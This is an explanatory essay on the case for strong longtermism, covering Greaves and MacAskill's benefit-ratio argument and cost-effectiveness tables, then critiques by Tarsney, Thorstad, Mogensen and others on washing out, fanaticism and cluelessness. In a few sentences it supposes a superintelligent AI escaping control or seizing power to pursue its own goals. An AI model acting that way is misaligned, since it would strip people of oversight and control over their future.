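# The Case for Strong Longtermism and Its Tests in the Global Priorities Institute's Working Papers

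## The thesis and the calculation behind it

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism is the further claim that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, made the case for it in a working paper that the institute issued in 2019. They rewrote the paper in 2021, and it became a book chapter in 2025.

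Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that under total utilitarianism (explained below), we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Nick Beckstead argued more broadly in a 2013 doctoral thesis that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the path our descendants follow over millions of years or more. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) aimed to make this line of thought more rigorous and remove some of its utilitarian premises.

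The institute behind the paper opened in January 2018 with £2 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page. It closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on unresolved questions about how to do the most good, counting everyone's good impartially. Its working-paper series took drafts from outsiders as well as staff, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*, and included both the argument for strong longtermism and some of the sharpest criticism of it.

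The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. Total utilitarianism measures how good an outcome is by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so an extra happy life counts the same whether it begins next year or in a million years. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of some permanent loss on a comparable scale. Greaves and MacAskill use expected values and total utilitarianism for convenience, and they think the case for strong longtermism still holds under most alternatives to both.

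### Two clauses and a ratio

"Most important" is vague, and the 2021 paper replaces it with something one can test. Axiological strong longtermism is the version of the thesis about value, as opposed to duty. It has two clauses, which apply to the most important decisions that people face today:

(i) any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future;

(ii) any option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

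The far future starts about 100 years after the decision. "Good" here means expected benefit, given what we know when we choose. Greaves and MacAskill measure that benefit against a world in which the money or time goes to waste. The thesis covers only three decisions: how a society spends resources that can go to any cause, how an individual donor does the same, and which career a person chooses.

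Both clauses follow from the benefit ratio. This is the best far-future benefit attainable without net harm in the near future, divided by the best attainable near-future benefit. Suppose the most we can do for the near future is worth 1 unit, and the most we can do for the far future without net near-future harm is worth 10, so the ratio is 10. The best option overall is then worth at least 10 units, and any option that delivers at least 90% of the best available total is worth at least 9. At most 1 of those units can be near-future benefit, so at least 8 must be far-future benefit. That is at least eight times the option's own near-future benefit, which establishes clause (ii), and at least 80% of the 10 units available to the far future, which establishes clause (i).

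In general, let the ratio be n and let "near-best" mean within a fraction ε of the best. A near-best option then has a far-future benefit at least (1 − ε)n − 1 times its near-future benefit, and at least a fraction 1 − ε − 1/n of the best available far-future benefit.

Unlike clause (ii), clause (i) holds only if we exclude every option that does net harm in the near future. Suppose we add to the example an option that does 100 units of good in the far future but 95 units of harm in the near future. Its total is 5, so the harmless option worth 10 is still the best overall, but it delivers only a tenth of the largest far-future benefit available. Greaves and MacAskill call the restriction innocuous in this context, which seems fair for a choice between bednets and asteroid surveys.

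The proof is short and hard to fault. What remains is to show that n is large, and for that one needs numbers.

### How many people are still to come

The first number is the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill estimate it from how long humanity might last and how many people might live in each century.

*Homo sapiens* has survived for over 200,000 years. If natural causes are the only danger, that record implies an expected future of at least 87,000 years. The typical mammalian species lasts between half a million and 6 million years, and Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. The United Nations projected in 2019 that the world's population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A future of a million years with 10 billion lives per century gives 10¹⁴ lives, or a hundred trillion.

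Larger scenarios give much higher numbers, which Greaves and MacAskill take from a technical report Toby Newberry wrote for the institute. There would be 10²⁷ lives if civilisation spreads through the solar system and 10³⁶ if it spreads across the Milky Way, or 10⁴⁵ if conscious digital minds are possible and count as people. Nobody knows how likely any of this is. But the expected number of lives is an average weighted by probability, so it tends to depend mostly on the largest scenario to which one gives any real probability. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average, while a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans adds 10³² lives to it.

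Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ expected future lives as their main estimate, and they think any reasonable figure is at least that high. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the biological Milky Way scenario is enough to produce it. They accept that many readers would be unconvinced by an argument that depends entirely on small credences in space settlement, so they repeat the calculations with two lower figures. The low estimate is 10¹⁸, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system and no chance of settling anything larger. The restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, which rules out space settlement and digital minds altogether.

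### Lives per hundred dollars

The benchmark for the near future is distributing insecticide-treated bednets. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that doing this in malarial regions saves a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future. They admit that a more speculative project might do better, and they leave out work against factory farming to avoid comparing species. They also leave out the nets' effects on the far future. Bednets could turn out to be the best option for the far future too, but Greaves and MacAskill think such a coincidence is unlikely.

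"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares malaria bed nets with four ways of reducing existential risk. For each of the four, it estimates how much $100 lowers the probability of catastrophe, then multiplies that reduction by the expected number of future lives.

Asteroids come first because the evidence on them is best. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, including every one at least 10 kilometres wide in 99% of the sky. The calculation assumes that a 10-kilometre impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that warning would let us cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion more, and the chance that one hits in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Multiplying the three probabilities and dividing by the cost gives a reduction in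 extinction risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100 spent.

For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill start from a paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic within a century. The estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill average the results of the two more cautious methods to get 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the risk by 1% in relative terms.

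The danger from artificial intelligence is that systems far more capable than humans could escape control or give a dictator permanent power. The calculation assumes a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1% of that risk. The spending would therefore lower the probability of such a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000.

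| Option | Cut in risk per $100 | Lives per $100, main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid detection | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
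| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Every other option is more effective than bednets on both the main and low estimates, and at least 12 million times as effective on the main one. The restricted estimate is the most interesting because it does not assume interstellar travel. On that estimate, the Spaceguard Survey is twice as effective as bednets, but NASA has already done that work. Of the options still open, only AI safety is more effective than bednets.

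Pandemic preparedness loses the comparison narrowly, and under deliberately harsh assumptions. The $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost, and it pays for general improvements to health systems, without a special focus on pathogens that might cause human extinction. If the same effect cost about $180 billion, the comparison would be a tie. The column therefore does not prove that only AI safety could work on an ordinary-sized future.

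Still, the restricted case depends on AI safety, which has the least well-supported inputs in the table. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide estimates of its cost-effectiveness. They assume that a dollar spent on it reduces risk more than 5,000 times as much as a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness. One of the two inputs behind this estimate, the probability of catastrophe, has some outside support. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI was 5%, fifty times the figure in the calculation. The other input, that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes, is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement.

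On the restricted estimate, AI safety spending saves the equivalent of one life per dollar, while bednets save one per $4,000. Even if $1 billion reduced the risk by 4,000 times less than assumed, 1 in 400 million instead of 1 in 100,000, AI safety would still match bednets. To get a lower figure for AI safety than for bednets, Greaves and MacAskill have to combine the restricted population with a 0.001% risk of AI catastrophe and a 0.001% success rate per $1 billion. That gives 0.001 lives per $100, and they call the combination unreasonable.

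This wide margin leaves room for the spending to help less than they think. But no margin of this sort helps if some of the spending makes matters worse, say by speeding up the technology it was supposed to make safe, because the expected benefit could then be zero or negative.

The inputs also date from 2020 or earlier, and the neglectedness of AI safety was bound to change. Greaves and MacAskill describe the field as extremely neglected, with a single major foundation, Open Philanthropy, focused on it and spending under $30 million a year. They say neglectedness is crucial to their argument because the first millions go to the best projects and later millions to worse ones. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best far-future projects. Short of that, returns could fall considerably and the restricted estimate would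 still favour AI safety over bed nets. If the next $1 billion did a thousandth of the good they assumed, $100 would still buy the equivalent of 0.1 lives, four times what it buys in nets. A higher price for nets would help the longtermist case slightly, since at $8,000 per life saved, $100 spent on nets would save 0.0125 lives instead of 0.025.

The calculation so far involves sums that only a government or a large foundation could spend. Greaves and MacAskill think the result carries over more or less in proportion to a single donor, whom they call Shivani. If $1 billion lowers a risk by 1 in 120,000, her $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 12 billion, and the good she could do by funding bednets instead shrinks by the same factor. Organisations working on these risks accept small donations. Small donors might achieve proportionally less if returns rise with scale, but diminishing returns seem more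 common, and those would favour her. Greaves and MacAskill treat doubts about acting on a chance of 1 in 12 billion as a separate objection.

### Why the effects might last

The multiplication in the table assumes that the effects of a dollar spent today reach every life that follows, for a million years or much longer. The effects of most actions don't last nearly that long. Planting a tree or founding a company changes the world for a while, and then the difference fades. If the expected effects of all our options fade fast enough, near-future benefits dominate and the benefit ratio is small. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. They accept it for some decisions but deny it for the ones they are concerned with.

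"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses the idea of a persistent state to explain how actions now could have very long-lasting effects. A persistent state is a set of possible conditions of the world. Once the world enters that set, it is expected to stay within it for an extremely long time. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other, then anyone who can shift the odds now, even slightly, has an effect that lasts as long as the world stays in that state.

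Human extinction is the obvious example of a persistent state, since the chance that humans would evolve a second time is minute. Greaves and MacAskill also count humanity's survival as a persistent state, although their recipe describes a world that has not yet entered either state, and humanity already exists. I doubt this matters much, because the argument needs only a long-lasting bad state that we might fall into and a long-lasting better one that we would lose. But survival would not be long-lasting if civilisation faced a high risk of extinction in every century.

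Their other example is a future controlled by an artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Such a system could copy itself without limit and would never die of old age. It might seize power to pursue its own goals, or an authoritarian leader might hand it power so that his ideology would outlive him. In both cases civilisation can remain large and populous, so the concern is how well the lives in it go.

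If a sceptic rejects every one of these interventions as too uncertain, Greaves and MacAskill still have two replies. Society could fund research into which far-future projects work, and later governments and donors could act on the findings. Or it could invest the money in a fund with a far-future mission and wait for a good opportunity. Risky assets returned around 7% a year in real terms between 1870 and 2015, while even a 90% chance that some future government misuses the fund within a century amounts to a risk of only about 2% a year. To reject the case as intractable, the sceptic would have to believe that nothing we can do now makes a worthwhile difference and that almost certainly nobody will ever find anything that does. That position is harder to defend, but both replies assume that more information would eventually favour some far-future project and that someone would then act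 on it.

### From 2019 to 2025

In September 2019, Greaves and MacAskill's working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* claimed that in "a wide class of decision situations", the best option lies within a fairly small set of options whose far-future effects are best. By 2021, the thesis instead covered the most important decisions facing us today.

That is easier to defend, although it seems slightly circular. The 2021 paper concludes that decisions about spending and careers are among the most important partly because they let us influence the far future. If we pick out the important decisions by their far-future stakes, we should expect those stakes to dominate them. This objection is not fatal, since most people would count how a society spends its money among the most important decisions anyway.

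Clause (ii) was also new in 2021. Under the older definition, the thesis was almost trivially true if the best option for the near future happened to be among the best for the far future. Clause (ii) requires the far-future benefits to be much larger than the near-future ones.

The biggest numerical change between the 2019 and 2021 versions was in the estimated number of future people. The 2019 version estimated 10¹⁵, based on a 1% chance that civilisation lasts a billion years at 10 billion lives per century. The main 2021 estimate is a billion times larger. Both versions assume that $1 billion cuts the risk of AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and the cost of saving a life with bednets rose only from $3,500 to $4,000. AI safety spending therefore went from about 35,000 times as good as bednets to 40 trillion times as good, almost entirely because of the larger population estimate. The evidence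 that the spending works had not changed. For a reader who distrusts the galactic scenarios, the 2019 population estimate is more useful, and it falls between the restricted and low estimates of 2021.

The later paper has fewer worked examples than the 2019 paper, which also covered speeding up progress, slowing climate change and improving the design of a future world government. Greaves and MacAskill put the last of these at 100 lives per $10,000, about 35 times as good as bednets. The later paper concentrates on extinction and AI, and mentions the risk of a totalitarian world government only in a footnote.

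They also changed their minds about which objections are most serious. In 2019 they named washing out. Two years later they named three others: the cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness (the worry that we have no adequate basis for judging which option has better consequences), and fanaticism (the readiness to give up a large certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one).

The latest statement of the case for strong longtermism is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). In a companion chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and the philosopher Christian Tarsney are franker than most advocates about how far the standard argument reaches. They argue that it establishes only a minimal longtermism, which holds that for a few risks and a few kinds of choice, spending a little more money now would do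 a very great deal of good. Many people take "longtermism" to mean a more expansive view, that nearly every choice should be decided by its effects on the far future, even after society has invested far more in that future. Greaves and Tarsney compare the two views without reaching a firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

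## Whether effects on the far future last

The washing-out hypothesis is about expected effects, not actual ones, which may never fade. A shopping trip, for example, changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born for centuries afterwards. But nobody can tell beforehand whether such changes will be good or bad, so they give no reason to prefer one shop to another. Greaves and MacAskill think work against extinction is different, because we can roughly foresee what it would achieve. Their calculation does not account for how soon later events might undo that work.

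*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, which Tarsney drafted in 2019 and published in *Synthese* in 2023, models whether effects on the far future last. Tarsney grants that the future is vast, but says we predict it badly. Experts' political forecasts get close to chance within about five years, and there is no record of forecasts over more than a century from which to judge their accuracy. He therefore asks whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predictably influence it shrinks. He thinks we mainly lack knowledge, since someone who knew the probability of every outcome could write instructions for world leaders and include enough startling, correct predictions to make them listen.

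To isolate the problem, he accepts total utilitarianism, precise probabilities and expected value maximisation. He then deliberately makes most of his empirical assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

### Two ways to spend a million dollars

A foundation with $1 million could spend it on public health in poor countries. At about $3,000 per life saved, that would save 333 lives, or about 10,000 years of healthy life at 30 years each. Or it could fund work on existential risk, such as research on new pathogens, to make it more likely that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. Tarsney ignores any benefit before then, so he starts counting much later than Greaves and MacAskill, whose far future begins after 100 years.

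The survival grant raises the probability of civilisation's survival by p, which Tarsney sets at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that if humanity spent a thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. Five billion workers would put in 10¹⁶ hours in that time. The grant pays ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total, and two trillionths of one percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

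This figure is extremely low, as Tarsney intends. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for this century imply about 2 × 10⁻¹² per $1 million for pandemic preparedness and 10⁻⁸ for AI safety.

Suppose the grant saves civilisation when it would otherwise have died out. The difference this makes lasts until some later event cancels it. A war or pathogen might destroy the civilisation later. Or another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to take humanity's place if humanity had died out. Tarsney writes r for the expected number of such events per year, so the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At r = 0.001, half of the expected difference is gone after about 700 years.

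He thinks r is probably below 1 in 100 a year, but sees no clear reason to rule out rates as low as 10⁻²⁰. He therefore calculates the value of the grant for a wide range of rates.

### Staying on Earth and spreading out

In Tarsney's steady-state model, humanity never leaves the solar system, and civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, about as much as it does today. The expected gain is p times that annual value times the expected duration of the difference, which is 1/r years unless the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable first. The survival grant beats the health grant only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could alone exceed it.

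In Tarsney's cubic growth model, humanity starts settling other stars in 1,000 years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, so the gain depends on the integral of t³e^(−rt), which is 6/r⁴, where r is the yearly rate of cancelling events. The break-even rate is now 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event in about 7,400 years. Tarsney finds it plausible, though far from obvious, that the true rate is lower.

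| Cancelling events per year (r) | Gain if civilisation stays constant | Gain if it spreads through space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

*Value of the survival grant in Tarsney's two models, as a multiple of the health grant.*

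If r falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the gain for a constant civilisation rises tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0012. For an expanding civilisation, it rises about ten thousandfold, from 3.3 to 33,000, because the difference lasts ten times as long and the settled volume has time to become a thousand times as large. The fourth-power rule is only approximate. The next tenfold fall in r multiplies the gain by about 1,400, because the settlers start to reach the edge of the Milky Way, where stars are much scarcer.

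The constant-civilisation column's very unfavourable result for longtermism depends on p as much as on r. If $1 million buys a reduction of 10⁻⁸, as Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures suggest, the break-even rate rises to 0.006 a year, with no space travel or population growth. The survival grant would then match the health grant even if a cancelling event occurred about every 170 years. Fading effects defeat the Earthbound case only when combined with a very low estimate of what the money achieves, and nobody has good evidence about how much it achieves.

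The models also affect which longtermist projects look best. Later generations can repeal a constitution, or adopt a good one that we didn't, so r is probably higher for political reform than for preventing extinction. The gains may also come relatively soon. In the expansion model with r at 1 in 100,000, 99% of the expected gain arrives within the first million years. Tarsney concludes that we should perhaps care much more about the next thousands or millions of years than about the billions after them.

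### When nobody knows r

Using only a best guess for r in either model would be a mistake. Suppose humanity will spread through space, and r is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The average rate is about 1 in 2,000, and at that rate the survival grant is worth about 0.005 health grants. But the expected gain is the average of the gains at the two possible rates, which is about 24 million health grants, nearly all of it from the possibility that r is low.

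Tarsney uses this to argue that small credences are enough to favour the survival grant. He thinks we should give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to expansion into space and, if that happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to a rate no higher than 1 in a million. The probability of both is then at least 1 in a million. If both hold, the survival grant is worth at least 47 million health grants, so its expected value is at least that of 47 health grants, even on his very low value of p.

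Tarsney also considers a future in which computers powered by whole stars run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives per star. If he adds a one-in-a-million credence in that future and a one-in-100 credence in travel at 80% of the speed of light, the figure rises to 160 billion health grants. The four assumptions have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁴. An anonymous reviewer suggested that probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ might be appropriate for the more exotic ones. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, but admits that the evidence is inconclusive.

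He concludes that the case for longtermism survives for someone who maximises expected value and is willing to act on tiny probabilities, but that on some plausible views of the world it survives only because of those probabilities.

Tarsney also notes a possibility that neither model captures. A civilisation might last for a billion years but keep moving between good and terrible conditions, so saving it could have an expected value near zero. He doubts that the good and bad periods would balance so exactly, but thinks the possibility deserves more work.

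### Why high risk makes survival worth less

David Thorstad, a philosopher from the institute, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for more work on it. People who want more of this work often say that the risk is high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

His simplest model comes from Ord. Every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction, which we can call q. If humanity survives this century, it gains v for this century, v for the next with probability 1 − q, and so on:

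v + (1 − q)v + (1 − q)²v + … = v/q

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from q to (1 − f)q, and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fq, so the expected gain is fq × v/q = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on the level of risk. At 20% risk per century, surviving this century is worth five more centuries in expectation, and a 10% relative cut in this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. At 1% risk, survival is worth 100 centuries, but the same relative cut adds only a tenth of a percentage point. The expected gain is a tenth of a century in both cases, and even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century.

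This result does not make existential risk work pointless, because a century of human life is still worth a great deal. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, each century contains 10 billion lives, and $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. Survival is then worth 50 billion lives, and AI safety spending saves the equivalent of 0.05 lives per $100. That is twice as good as bednets, though far below the 100 lives per $100 in the restricted estimate. Only 0.04 of those 0.05 lives come after this century, which is 1.6 times the 0.025 lives that bednets save in the near future. If AI safety spending were far more effective, its benefits within this century would grow too, and the later benefits would still be only four times as large. Existential risk work could therefore be an excellent use of money even if strong longtermism is false.

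Thorstad tries several ways to restore the astronomical value of reducing existential risk. Cutting risk by 10% in every future century, from a starting level of 20%, adds only five-ninths of a century's value. Assuming growth helps more. If the value of a century rises with the cube of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk alone is worth about 60 centuries when risk is 20%, and 75 million when it is 0.2%. Assuming a higher risk therefore lowers the value of the cut even more than it does without growth, for the same reason that r matters so much in Tarsney's expansion model.

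The most promising reply is that risk is high now but will fall steeply later, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries, or 160 if risk drops to 0.01%. But the dangerous period has to be short. If it lasts twenty centuries and risk then falls to 0.1%, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving that long. Thorstad compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to one who faces that chance every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on survival, while the second does better to enjoy the time left.

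Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Arguments that humanity will grow wiser lack detail. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model predicts, but that model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but much less from engineered diseases or hostile AI. Thorstad leaves aside the idea that advanced AI might end the perils by managing the other risks. This is a large omission because an AI in lasting control of civilisation is one of Greaves and MacAskill's main examples of a persistent state.

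The calculation in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" already relies on risk falling. Its restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives assumes that humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries, which implies a long-run risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. The paper puts the risk from AI alone this century at about 1 in 1,000, ten times higher, and describes even that estimate as highly conservative.

But we need not be confident that risk will fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply posted online, argues, as Tarsney does, that some credence in near-zero future risk is enough to keep the expected value very large. If we give the 10¹⁴-life future a 1% chance and ignore every other scenario, the expected number of lives is 10¹², and AI safety saves the equivalent of one life per $100, forty times as many per dollar as bednets. To reject this reply, one must think that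 very long futures become less likely at least as fast as they become longer. Thorstad's reasons to doubt that risk will fall don't seem strong enough to justify that belief.

### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a broader complaint about calculations of this kind.

The first alleged mistake is to count risk over the whole future instead of century by century. Nick Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming a billion more years on Earth. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about 2 in a million. Thorstad thinks it is misleading to call lowering the risk to that level a small change, and doubts that anyone alive today could do it.

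Another mistake is to ignore background risk. Preventing a pandemic achieves less if something else is likely to kill us soon afterwards. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose work Greaves and MacAskill use for pandemics, estimated in one of their models that biosecurity saves a year of life for between $31 and $1,600. Thorstad adds a background risk of 20% per century and assumes that the spending reduces risk only in this century. The cost per year of life then rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million, compared with his figure of about $100 for the best global health charities.

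The third is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. On such projections, a war or famine that shrinks the population might prevent a tenth or a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would, a much smaller gap than the usual longtermist figures suggest. Thorstad credits this point to Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who published *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* in 2025.

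Thorstad applies the same criticism to Tarsney's expansion model. Settlers might take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, five light years away. Humanity would then spread at 0.5% of the speed of light, and the break-even value of r would fall from 0.000135 to 0.0000145. The slower speed weakens Tarsney's argument from uncertainty more than Thorstad points out, reducing the guaranteed 47 health grants to about 0.04. Tarsney can recover the result by allowing some chance of much lower r or much larger populations per star, or by adopting a less severe value of p. The first two options make the conclusion depend on even less likely futures.

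### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

In Tarsney's example, the advantage of the survival grant could depend on outcomes with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. A more optimistic reader might have to ignore outcomes with a total probability of 10⁻⁸ before the health grant looked better. Many people think it is fanatical to act on chances this small.

That reaction is surprisingly hard to turn into a rule. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas construct a chain of gambles. The first swap exchanges a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of a vastly greater one, which seems a good trade. Each later swap cuts the probability by another 0.1% in return for something vastly greater again. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is about 2 × 10⁻²². If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive,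 the last is better than the certain benefit. To avoid fanaticism, one must either refuse some swap, and so turn down an enormous gain because of a tiny drop in probability, or give up transitivity.

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), prefers accepting fanaticism to rejecting it. One of his arguments is that people who reject it must sometimes make judgements they know they would abandon if they learned more, no matter what they learned. The new information could be about distant times and places that neither option affects.

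Tarsney looks for a middle way in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020). He allows people to ignore small probabilities unless the gamble is stochastically dominant, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Value here means the value of the whole world, which is already very uncertain for reasons unrelated to our choice. Because of this uncertainty, a small chance of a very good outcome can dominate a safe option that it would not dominate if the two were compared in isolation. Tarsney thinks this probably requires even opponents of fanaticism to favour existential risk reduction when it has the higher expected value, but he calls cases like the $1 million grant borderline.

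Greaves and MacAskill accept that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences, but they deny that society's chances of making a difference are tiny. On their figures, $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Wearing a seat belt isn't considered fanatical, even on journeys with a much smaller risk of death than that. This comparison covers only the chance that the money works, while Tarsney's worry also concerns the chance that the future is vast. But multiplying the 1 in 100,000 by a 1% credence in the 10¹⁴-life future gives 1 in 10 million, which is still far larger than 10⁻¹⁸. If their AI figure is even roughly right, the case for a society to act does not depend on extremely small probabilities.

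On the same figures, an individual who donates $10,000 has a much smaller chance of averting a catastrophe, one in ten billion. Under a rule against acting on chances this small, each of 100,000 such donors should keep their money, even if the rule would allow the same $1 billion to be spent on a single public project.

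## Whether we can tell which option is better

We may be unable to tell whether a grant to prevent extinction would lower the risk, or whether the later effects of bednets would outweigh the lives they save, and so whether either is worth funding. This is the problem of cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman raised it against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. He argued that if consequences matter, all of them matter, and we can foresee very few of them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

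### When unknown effects cancel out

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that most cases of this kind are harmless. Helping an old woman across the road changes who is born later, as a shopping trip does. These effects almost certainly matter more than the help itself, and there is no reason to think they actually cancel out. If each effect is a random step of one unit up or down, the total after a million steps is typically about 800 units from zero.

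The unforeseeable effects of helping the woman or walking past her cancel out in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. We should give the two possibilities equal probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

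Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, and you list the options as "red" and "not red", the probability that the book is red is one half. If you list ten possible colours instead, it is one tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Medical researchers use a restricted version whenever they start from a neutral assumption about whether a drug works. The two stories about the dictator match in every detail, unlike "red" and "not red".

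Other choices have no such symmetry. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable effects tend to be better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is bednets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are inconclusive, but that doesn't justify treating them as equally strong.

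Greaves is unsure how much this should trouble us. Choosing a degree, having children and going to war have the same structure, yet most people make a judgement and live with it. Donors may worry too much, or their discomfort may have some other source.

### Bednets and Batman

Mogensen illustrates the problem with a comparison that should be easy. By the GiveWell estimate he uses, the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,480. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a critically ill child a special experience, such as a day as Batman's sidekick.

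Mogensen first argues that long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations. Bednets could affect population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and therefore the risk of human extinction. Any change in that risk would be minute, but if the future is as large as longtermists believe, a change of even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could matter far more than the child's life. He accepts a central longtermist claim and uses it to question how we rank charities.

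Mogensen then argues that our evidence about these effects supports only imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Studies disagree about whether saving children makes the population rise or fall, because parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. Assigning a single probability would imply more knowledge than we have. He thinks a reasonable set includes at least one function on which granting the wish does more expected good than providing the nets.

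His remaining premise is the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set. If one function favours Make-A-Wish, someone who cares only about doing the most good is permitted to donate to it. Mogensen claims only that nobody has refuted the rule.

A simple example shows how little a near-term advantage counts under these premises. Suppose option A does 1,000 units of near-term good and option B does 10. Across the set of functions, the far-future difference ranges from 1,000,000 units in B's favour to 1,000,000 in A's. A's overall advantage then ranges from −999,010 to +1,000,990, so both options are permissible. If A's near-term good were 100 times larger, the range would be −900,010 to +1,099,990, and both would still be permissible. By contrast, under a single function with an expected far-future difference of zero,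 the original A would be better by 990 units.

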